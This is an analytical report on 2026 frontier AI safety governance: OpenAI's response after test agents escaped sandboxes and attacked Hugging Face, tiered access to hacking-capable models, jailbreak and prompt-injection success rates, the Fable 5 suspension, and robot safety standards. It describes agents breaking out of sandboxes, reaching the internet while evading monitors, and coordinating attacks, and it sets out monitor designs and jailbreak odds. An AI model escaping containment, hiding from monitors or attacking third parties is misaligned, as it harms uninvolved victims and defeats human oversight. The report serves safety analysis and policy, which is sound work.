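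2. Keep the live internet out of training. An agent cannot break into a company it cannot reach. Training also raises a longer-term risk, because a model that earns a reward by going out of bounds becomes more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the July model. In August it still allowed some lower-risk research to fetch live web pages case by case. The complete ban for frontier-model training was in place by October, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

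3. Monitor every run in which a capable agent uses tools. OpenAI's system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power used to run the model. At that price, a research team under pressure will want exemptions, so the requirement has to be fixed before the run begins.

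4. Pause unless someone can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI's August rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the run, and they decided they did not have one. Under the new rule, they need a reason to let it continue.

5. Get stronger evidence of alignment before scaling up. The smaller runs that OpenAI now does first can catch bad habits while the model is less capable, but they may miss behaviour that appears only at scale. In July, agents became more likely to join the message board as they spent more effort on a task, so a short, cheap run could have looked safe.

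Even with the 30-minute rule, an agent could have about an hour before anyone pauses it, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents spent days preparing the attack, but it may be too slow for a model that can do the same work in an afternoon. OpenAI is building a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if staff don't answer an alert quickly, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

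The checklist doesn't require a named person to approve lowering a model's refusals. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it reviews individual research tasks before bringing them back. Those rules apply after something goes wrong. A safety case written before training could fill the gap if it covers the choice of safeguards as well as the strength of the sandbox.

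### The pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning described earlier was part of the same effort. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

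Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's commitment in August may have been the first by a leading AI company to slow one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. No regulator ordered the delay, and none had to agree before work resumed.

The 11-day pause after the DNS incident of September 20 was broader, covering internal use of the most capable models as well as training. (Singh dates the incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause ending on October 1 fits September 20.) During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI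 fixed these problems before it resumed training.

The company was somewhat reassured by the exercise because it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It is still unclear how many routes a determined agent could exploit with some effort. These weaknesses had remained after two months of work to harden the same environments, which is a good reason to keep monitoring even the best sandbox.

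The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, and Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But OpenAI could run the exercise only by running hacking agents against its own systems, so it needed the same precautions as the tests it was meant to make safer.

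In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting external evaluations reduces the chance of another breach but also removes one of the few independent checks on what a model can do. If the halt is long, a developer could have only its own results to use when deciding whether to release a model.

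### Who may be liable

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not fit these cases well. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to attack a real company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the current law to bring charges over such hacks.

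Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expressed the opposing intuition at a Senate hearing. He said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. Ohm and Bailey may not disagree much, since Ohm is describing the acts and Bailey is describing the state of mind that the law requires.

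Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, argues that developers lose this defence as incidents add up. The first company could say it did not know its agents would behave this way, but after several break-ins a developer knows what can happen. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is still different from knowing that a particular run will end in a crime, so the argument is more persuasive when the developer has had a warning about the same test. OpenAI's staff linked the June alert to ExploitGym two weeks before agents from that evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

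Other legal routes depend less on intent. The Federal Trade Commission could treat an unauthorised hack as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and victims could bring civil suits. In a negligence claim, a court would normally ask whether the developer took reasonable care. The decision to make the model refuse less is central to that question because people made it and could have chosen otherwise. If an outside contractor ran the test, the court would also have to decide which company was responsible for keeping the test isolated.

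OpenAI's checklist could eventually count against developers that ignore it. Before July 2026, a company could plausibly argue that few people expected hundreds of test agents to organise an attack on an uninvolved third party. A company that now runs the same kind of test without monitoring will find that argument much harder to make.

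## Choosing who gets the hacking ability, and when to take it back

After learning what a model can do, a developer has to decide which outsiders may use its hacking ability and how much of it they get. The choices range from not releasing the model to offering a public product that refuses dangerous requests. In between, a developer can give a closed group of defenders access, sell one model with two levels of safeguards, vet individual users, or build a separate version for security work. This order is only rough, because a developer can give a very strong tool to a few people and a weaker one to everybody. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than one of these arrangements at once.

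### No release, or a closed group

Keeping a model inside the company is the surest protection against misuse by outsiders, because they can't jailbreak a model they can't access. But it does nothing to control the model's own behaviour, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it leaves defenders without the model's help while other developers catch up.

A company can make up for some of this by looking for flaws itself. OpenAI now uses a significant amount of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. But the company can search only code it has access to, which excludes a bank's private systems.

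Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and released it only to a closed group of organisations that maintain important software. The terms of the programme, called Project Glasswing, restrict them to cybersecurity work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the members, and reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.

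The argument for limiting access to a closed group is that a few organisations can repair software that billions of people use before attackers have a comparable tool. The model's early results made these repairs seem urgent. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find ways to take over a computer remotely, and had complete, working exploits the next morning. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

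Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Its review under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic held the model back anyway, largely because of its hacking ability. The company deserves credit for its caution, but its policy looks weaker because it would have allowed a general release. Because the decision was discretionary, outsiders had no written condition for ending the restriction, and so no standard for judging the change when Anthropic released a more capable model to the public nine weeks later.

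Within the group, Anthropic monitors requests but doesn't block them. Its classifiers flag work that is almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm, along with exploit development, which has some honest uses, and searching for security flaws, which is usually honest. Anthropic said that in a public model with strong hacking skills, it would block the almost-never-innocent work and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

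Some people doubted that safety was the whole reason for the restriction, including a commenter quoted by InfoQ who suspected that the model was also extremely expensive to run. Anthropic sold the next model in the series two months later at twice the price of its ordinary one, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the restriction. Another commenter made the more serious objection that hundreds of millions of embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, cannot easily receive updates. A head start doesn't help their owners much, because the flaw stays in the device even after the software's maker has fixed it.

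### One model with two levels of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, in most cases an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Fable 5 still answers a request for help with a slow database, but someone who asks for an exploit gets whatever Opus 4.8 will provide.

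This arrangement lets the public use a powerful model for ordinary work before the hacking problem is solved. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable. Security engineers are probably interrupted much more often than the average user, because their normal work looks like what Anthropic wants to block. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company might block some benign requests at first.

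Selling one model in two forms leaves the dangerous skill in the public version. Anyone who finds a reliable way past Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. Within three days of the launch, the US government believed this had happened.

### Vetted users and models built for security work

OpenAI vets applicants to Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In June the programme already included a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). On August 10, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model without the classifiers that screen ordinary customers' hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, which also refuse fewer requests.

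The company compared the versions on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login.

| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference on these requests because Sol's own training still led it to refuse them. It should make more difference to the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins, but this test does not measure that work.

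Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber also differ mostly in how often they refuse. Sol with Blue access did better than the specialised model under ExploitBench's standard limits. Sol could do much of the work but usually refused direct requests for it. When OpenAI approves a customer for Red, it is therefore mainly deciding to remove refusals, although GPT-5.6-Cyber was more skilled on some other tests.

Because the relaxed model refuses fewer requests, vetting has to prevent more of the misuse. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires them to attest that their work is legal, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since September 1, it has also required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. A criminal who stole an account would get both the relaxed model and the owner's good reputation, a risk OpenAI includes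 in its threat model for Astra.

An attacker might not need the account if they can hijack a defender's agent. These agents often read hostile material, such as a suspicious file, which can contain instructions meant to take control of them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled, so attacks may succeed more often against a model with some of them removed. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to keep their agents in a sandbox, away from important systems and the open internet.

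Governments are among the vetted users. OpenAI gives NATO's communications agency access to its cybersecurity models, and NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, while Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. These users are easy to identify and have a lot to defend, but some governments also attack other countries' networks, so knowing who a user is doesn't show how they will use the models. OpenAI also supported a 2026 exercise, organised by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, in which participants built and ran AI agents for "cyber operations". The exercise emphasised human oversight.

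The most powerful tool available is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research and announced on November 5. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which tests attacks on software over a network, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-6 Cyber also seems to add considerable skill. The Vanguard USA relays a CyberScoop report that quotes OpenAI as saying the model outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

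OpenAI started with a select group of Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes several restrictions that don't depend on trusting the customer. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has permission to do, limits requests that could severely harm essential services, and by default accepts requests to its programming interface only from approved networks. Someone who stole a customer's password would also have to get onto the customer's network.

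The model also stays within its limits more often. Without special safety instructions, it broke them in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for the older GPT-5.6-Cyber. This matters a lot for a model that rarely refuses, because even a customer with honest intentions can lose control of an agent.

An outside test shows why OpenAI kept some refusals even for vetted users. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, ran the model in a mock power plant. The test uncovered two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, which trigger circuit breakers to cut the power. The flaws could expose the logic that controls when the relays do this. OpenAI refined the model's safeguards after the test.

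### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after it first warned that the model might reach its Critical level for hacking.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test it before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. During August, the company strengthened the safeguards and required Astra models to pass an alignment test and go through a period of restricted use before more of its own staff could use them as coding agents. On September 1, it announced that it rated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release, which began on September 3.

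Outsiders therefore learned that Astra was Critical only two days before it went on sale. The system card, with most of the evidence, came out on the day of release, so outsiders who wanted to challenge OpenAI's reasoning had to do so after the launch. The company may still have weighed the decision carefully, since its Safety Advisory Group had seen a fuller Safeguards Report before making its recommendation.

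OpenAI released Astra to the public with hacking skill and several layers of protection. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests, which withdraws some of its ability without closing the account. OpenAI first allowed a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work. By early November, it was reporting results for Astra with Blue access.

A general release has an advantage over the narrower options because most people want a model like Astra for work unrelated to hacking. It also relies the most on the model's refusals.

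### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try more than once.

If the model refuses with probability *r* and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − *r*ⁿ. For Astra, ten attempts give 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. (It is a coincidence that this matches Sol's refusal rate.)

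| Attempts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83% | Nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra and between two and three to get past Sol. Better refusals would delay a determined attacker by a few minutes.

The attempts are not fully independent, though. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreak prompts always work on Astra and the rest never do. Someone who repeats the same prompt ten times still has only an 8.5% chance, while someone who tries ten prompts picked at random has a 59% chance. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which improves their odds. Once a prompt works, they can reuse it or sell it, so the next success may take only one attempt.

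OpenAI says that attacker models wrote the test prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score is partly due to how the test was made, and neither score measures how the models handle ordinary traffic. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It also ran a separate test in which the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which is closer to what a persistent criminal would do.

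The other assumption, that nothing else stands in the attacker's way, is false. The jailbreak tests deliberately measure the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these extra layers. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. If something looks dangerous, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if the larger model also flags it. Repeated alerts can lead to a review of the whole account.

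Additional safeguards can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers that get past Astra's refusals, the chance of success on each attempt falls to 0.85%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls from 59% to about 8%. If OpenAI also closes the account after the third attempt, the chance is about 2.5%.

These figures would be too optimistic if the layers failed together. A story that makes a request look innocent may get it past both the model and the classifier, and a banned attacker can open another account. Some attackers don't need a jailbreak at all. OpenAI's threat model includes people who split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts. The model answers these requests because each one, taken alone, gives it little reason to refuse. OpenAI has tried to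 counter this by letting its safeguards take earlier conversations into account.

### What defenders gain, and what blocking costs them

The argument for giving defenders wide access is that they find and fix flaws. Most counts of these flaws come from OpenAI, and IBTimes Australia notes that independent verification of the results for GPT-6 Cyber is limited.

| Who searched, and with what | Flaws found | Repairs |
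|---|---|---|
| ENISA, OpenAI models | 4 in software that EU institutions use | Fixes published for all 4 |
| CERT Polska, OpenAI models | 6 in MikroTik's router software | Fixes released |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Over 400 in an operating system kernel, at least 5 in a mobile system, 3 in a database, 2 in V8 | Google fixed a V8 flaw; disclosure and repair of the others under way in August |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | 81 in Firefox, 588 in the Linux kernel | Mozilla began adding fixes; 304 critical findings disclosed with proposed patches |

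The government results are smaller but more convincing, because the agencies checked the flaws themselves and the software's makers published fixes. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, tested its findings on real systems and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. In a separate review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the EU institutions' own emergency team, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. False alarms waste the time of maintainers, who are often volunteers, so accuracy matters almost as much as the number of flaws found.

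Accounts differ on how many of GPT-6 Cyber's findings have been fixed. The Vanguard USA relayed a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched all the flaws. ETV Bharat says that other fixes were still in progress after OpenAI disclosed the 304 critical findings. The second account seems more likely given the number of findings. If it is right, the model may have found serious flaws faster than people could fix them.

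The search was also cheap. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $2,000 for each of the 588 previously unknown flaws. The low cost helps defenders, but it would also help a criminal group, which might need only one flaw.

Defenders have good reason to want working exploits as well as lists of flaws, because an exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and helps an overworked team decide what to fix first. For example, while searching Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found that 30 known problems were more severe than people had thought. A model that finds flaws but refuses to exploit them can't provide this evidence.

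Refusals therefore weaken security when they block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that even Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download open-weight models and use them with the guardrails removed. Their argument is strongest for skills that open models already have, and weaker for skills that only Astra or GPT-6 Cyber has, since attackers cannot yet get those from a model they can download.

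Even an accurate classifier will block many honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It will flag about ten honest requests for every malicious one it catches. A developer can reduce these errors by asking people to prove who they are, which is the main argument for trusted access.

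OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might also interrupt ordinary users during long tasks and work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to approve the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Without such help, vetting would favour large companies that can afford the service and have staff to handle the application.

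### Taking access back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a single answer, cut off one user or shut down access for every customer. The response should depend on what has gone wrong. If a vetted user attacks a system outside the approved scope, closing that account deals with most of the problem. If someone discovers a jailbreak that works on only one kind of request, the developer can usually strengthen its classifiers without cutting off other users.

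Withdrawing the whole model makes sense when the argument for releasing it no longer holds. The clearest case is a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities) that the developer cannot quickly stop. Another is repeated attacks that the model starts on its own, because better vetting of users would not prevent them. Developers would do well to write these conditions down before release, when they have less to lose by being strict.

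Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline before anyone had publicly shown that such a condition was met. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026), a post on the blog of the security company Bright Defense, attributes the discovery to security testing at Amazon, but the claim needs a stronger source.

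Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

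It makes sense to compare what a jailbreak unlocks with what other models already offer, because withdrawing Fable would not take a widely available ability away from attackers. But a trivial demonstration can reveal a weakness that someone else could use to do more harm, and if every developer measures itself against its rivals, the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone deciding that it should. The public also has only Anthropic's description of the evidence, and Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back.

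The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company went further than the order required because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A more selective shutdown would have needed information that Anthropic had never collected. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls for determining their users' nationality.

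The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Some US organisations got Mythos back early under a separate government approval. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bright Defense counts 18 days of suspension and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19, perhaps because only one of them includes the evening of June 12. McCann reports that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access. The government might have found a real weakness, or these measures might have been a concession to end the dispute.

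OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol for a different reason. Before the launch, it showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI released Sol on June 26 to about 20 partners, each approved by the government. It calls Sol the first frontier model that an American company launched under a government-managed access list. This went beyond the voluntary reviews in a June 2 executive order.

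Nobody had reported a jailbreak of Sol, and OpenAI rated the model below Critical. The government has not made its reasons public, but hacking ability is the most likely concern. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said Sol's largest gains were in cybersecurity, and the company was working with the administration on a framework for a cybersecurity order at the time. OpenAI accepted the request as the quickest route to a wider release, but said such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. By August, Sol was in general use with its ordinary safeguards.

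Sol's customers lost some time, whereas Fable's lost a tool they had already started to rely on. A limited launch is much easier to reverse because the developer knows the users and can warn them. It also leaves fewer exploits in circulation. People keep any exploits they copied before the shutdown, and the developer may have to use its records to work out whose software is at risk. Anthropic had begun keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that it admitted hurt its relationship with customers.

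## Which rules govern a decision to let an agent control a robot

A developer can compare a model's hacking skill with a published threshold, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a threshold for control of a robot, and Anthropic does not appear to have one either. Instead, the developer's own robot-safety practices govern the decision, along with rules that engineers and lawmakers wrote for machinery, mostly before anyone could direct a machine by talking to it.

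### What the frameworks leave out

Besides the three areas it tracks, OpenAI keeps a looser list of "research categories", abilities that might contribute to severe harm but are not ready for formal thresholds. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Long-range autonomy comes closest to covering robots, since a robot that works alone for hours is highly autonomous. But OpenAI defines it as enough independence to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyber attack, so it does not cover a robot that is dangerous only to the people beside it. In May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and its newer legal document did not add robots.

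Google DeepMind's framework leaves more room to add a level for robots. The company says it is still looking for other areas of severe risk and may create more of its lower, "tracked" levels. A robot level would fit among these without changing the framework's structure.

None of the areas Anthropic reviewed for Claude Mythos Preview obviously covers a robot arm, but the company could still discuss one in its risk reports, as it can with hacking.

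The omission follows from the frameworks' focus on catastrophic harm. If a robot crushes a worker's hand, the harm is plausible, measurable and immediate, which meets three of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a capability. It fails the other two because it is neither new nor severe enough. A company would also gain little by treating workplace accidents as potential catastrophes, because machinery law already covers them.

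That reasoning assumes each robot is a separate danger, which isn't true when many robots run one model. Suppose a developer sends a faulty update to 200,000 humanoids and 1% of them gravely injure someone before anyone can stop them. Those 2,000 grave injuries would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The threshold in its legal document is lower, at more than 50 deaths. If one robot in 1,000 killed someone, just over 50,000 robots would be enough to reach it, provided OpenAI counted the deaths as one incident. The objection that the harm isn't new is also weaker here, because in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year, nobody could put the same mistake into that many general-purpose machines at once.

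A single robot could cause serious harm if it worked in the wrong place. One that opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant can hurt people far away, almost regardless of how strong its arm is. The danger is clearest with an armed robot, which is designed to do harm. Product rules do not cover armed robots, because the EU's machinery law excludes weapons and the main standard for personal care robots excludes military ones.

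### Google DeepMind's three layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through every slice. The safeguards fall into three groups.

Semantic safeguards concern the meaning of a task. A robot may be physically able to hand over a hot cup of coffee, but it should not hand one to a toddler. In the Gemini Robotics system, an embodied reasoning model makes most of these judgments. It observes the room, plans the steps and calls the vision-language-action model to carry them out. It can decline to call that model for a step it judges unsafe.

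Physical safeguards limit a robot's movement regardless of what the models output. The vision-language-action model produces numbers that represent robot actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a version that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends passing these numbers through low-level controllers that plan collision-free motion, keep the robot balanced and control its force. It also recommends hardware-specific safety mechanisms, which would include features such as an emergency stop. These recommendations are for whoever builds the robot, so Google DeepMind supplies the part that reasons about danger but leaves much of the physical prevention to other companies.

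Operational safeguards concern who uses the robot and where. Google DeepMind explains these less than its other safeguards, but they include its conditions of use. The company warns that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that safe use is the customer's responsibility. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits use of the reasoning model in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that rules out almost any strong robot working beside people, so the clause protects the company more than it guides customers.

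The layers can also fail together. If a camera is dirty, the reasoning model and the movement model may both fail to detect a child. A force limit in the controller would still help, since it doesn't depend on the camera. This is a good reason to keep at least one layer free of AI.

### What changed in July and November 2026

In July 2026 Google DeepMind both expanded what its robots can do and added safeguards. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that earlier models moved only a humanoid's upper body for tabletop tasks, while the new one controls the whole body, so the robot can walk, crouch and carry things across a room. Robots of different types can also work as a team, and the on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

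The new reasoning model is better at detecting people and can safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind also introduced a test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Anyone can build on the reasoning model through Google's programming interface, but only early partners received the models that produce movement. This restriction is probably Google DeepMind's most effective operational safeguard, and it resembles OpenAI's practice of giving its strongest hacking models to a few vetted customers.

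The documentation does not fully cover the new abilities. The reasoning model's card describes the risk analysis in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) as still relevant, although that report dates from when the models controlled only a robot's upper body. For tests of agent behaviour, the card refers to a new safety report. The on-device model's card is more explicit about its limits. Google DeepMind evaluated that model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control. Google DeepMind did update its advice to robot makers. The earlier *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* asked for controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, and the 2026 version also asks for controllers that maintain balance.

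Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10. According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, the model uses "inference-time reasoning guidance", meaning it reasons about hazards as it moves and steers around them. The July safeguard let a robot stop when someone approached, and the new model can also choose another path. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that safe completion of tasks near people rose by 43% in the company's own tests, which no outsider has verified. A general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, now supervises the robot's decisions. Access is still limited to partners. One of them, the robot maker Apptronik, tried the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories.

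It is unclear who at Google DeepMind has to approve such a trial. The company's *Gemini Robotics 2* page mentions its Responsibility and Safety Council but does not describe any power to refuse a release. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Vikas Sindhwani, who leads the company's robot-safety team, described the move from screens to physical action as a profound escalation of risk. It is odd, then, that the company's framework for its gravest risks has no entry for that move, even at the lower, tracked level.

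### Standards for robots near people

Machine-safety standards are much more exact. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job. The requirements are less strict for a class of robots with a mass of at most 10 kg per arm, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second.

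The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" in favor of "collaborative application". An arm that is safe beside a worker when it holds a sponge is unsafe when it holds a knife. Robot engineers have turned this distinction between capability and affordance into a rule: the integrator has to assess the whole arrangement, including the tool, the task and the people nearby.

One accepted way for people and robots to share a space is to limit the force of any contact. The limits depend on the part of the body. An earlier technical specification, now absorbed into the 2025 edition, allows about 140 newtons when a robot clamps a hand but only 65 on the face. Another way is to keep the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time. The required distance is roughly how far the person and the robot travel while the robot reacts and brakes, plus a margin for error.

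Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second toward an arm that is moving toward her at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake, it needs about 0.9 metres between them, before any margin, to stop before reaching her. If an AI model has to detect her first and takes half a second, that distance grows to about 2.2 metres. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes sub-second speed as necessary for physical robots to operate safely, but even a half-second delay can require more space than a crowded workshop has.

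Reliability is a harder problem than speed. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its 1.5 models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its July announcement calls a safe stop "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards" but does not claim certification for the newer generation. A safety-rated control has to meet a stated failure rate. Level d, the usual requirement for an industrial robot's main safety functions, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer that relied on testing alone would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that it met this level. That is 1,000 robots running day and night for four months. The developer would arguably have to start again with each new version of the model.

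Engineers normally avoid this by building the safety function from simple parts with known failure rates, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes. They can then let the AI model move the robot without relying on it to keep people safe.

Outside factories, the usual standard is ISO 13482, first published in 2014, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. It addresses hazards from a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions and, where appropriate, harm to pets and property. But it was written for machines with a few fixed purposes, and an assessor has far more hazards to consider with a humanoid that will attempt any chore. ISO has been working on a revision that would extend the standard to service robots in general.

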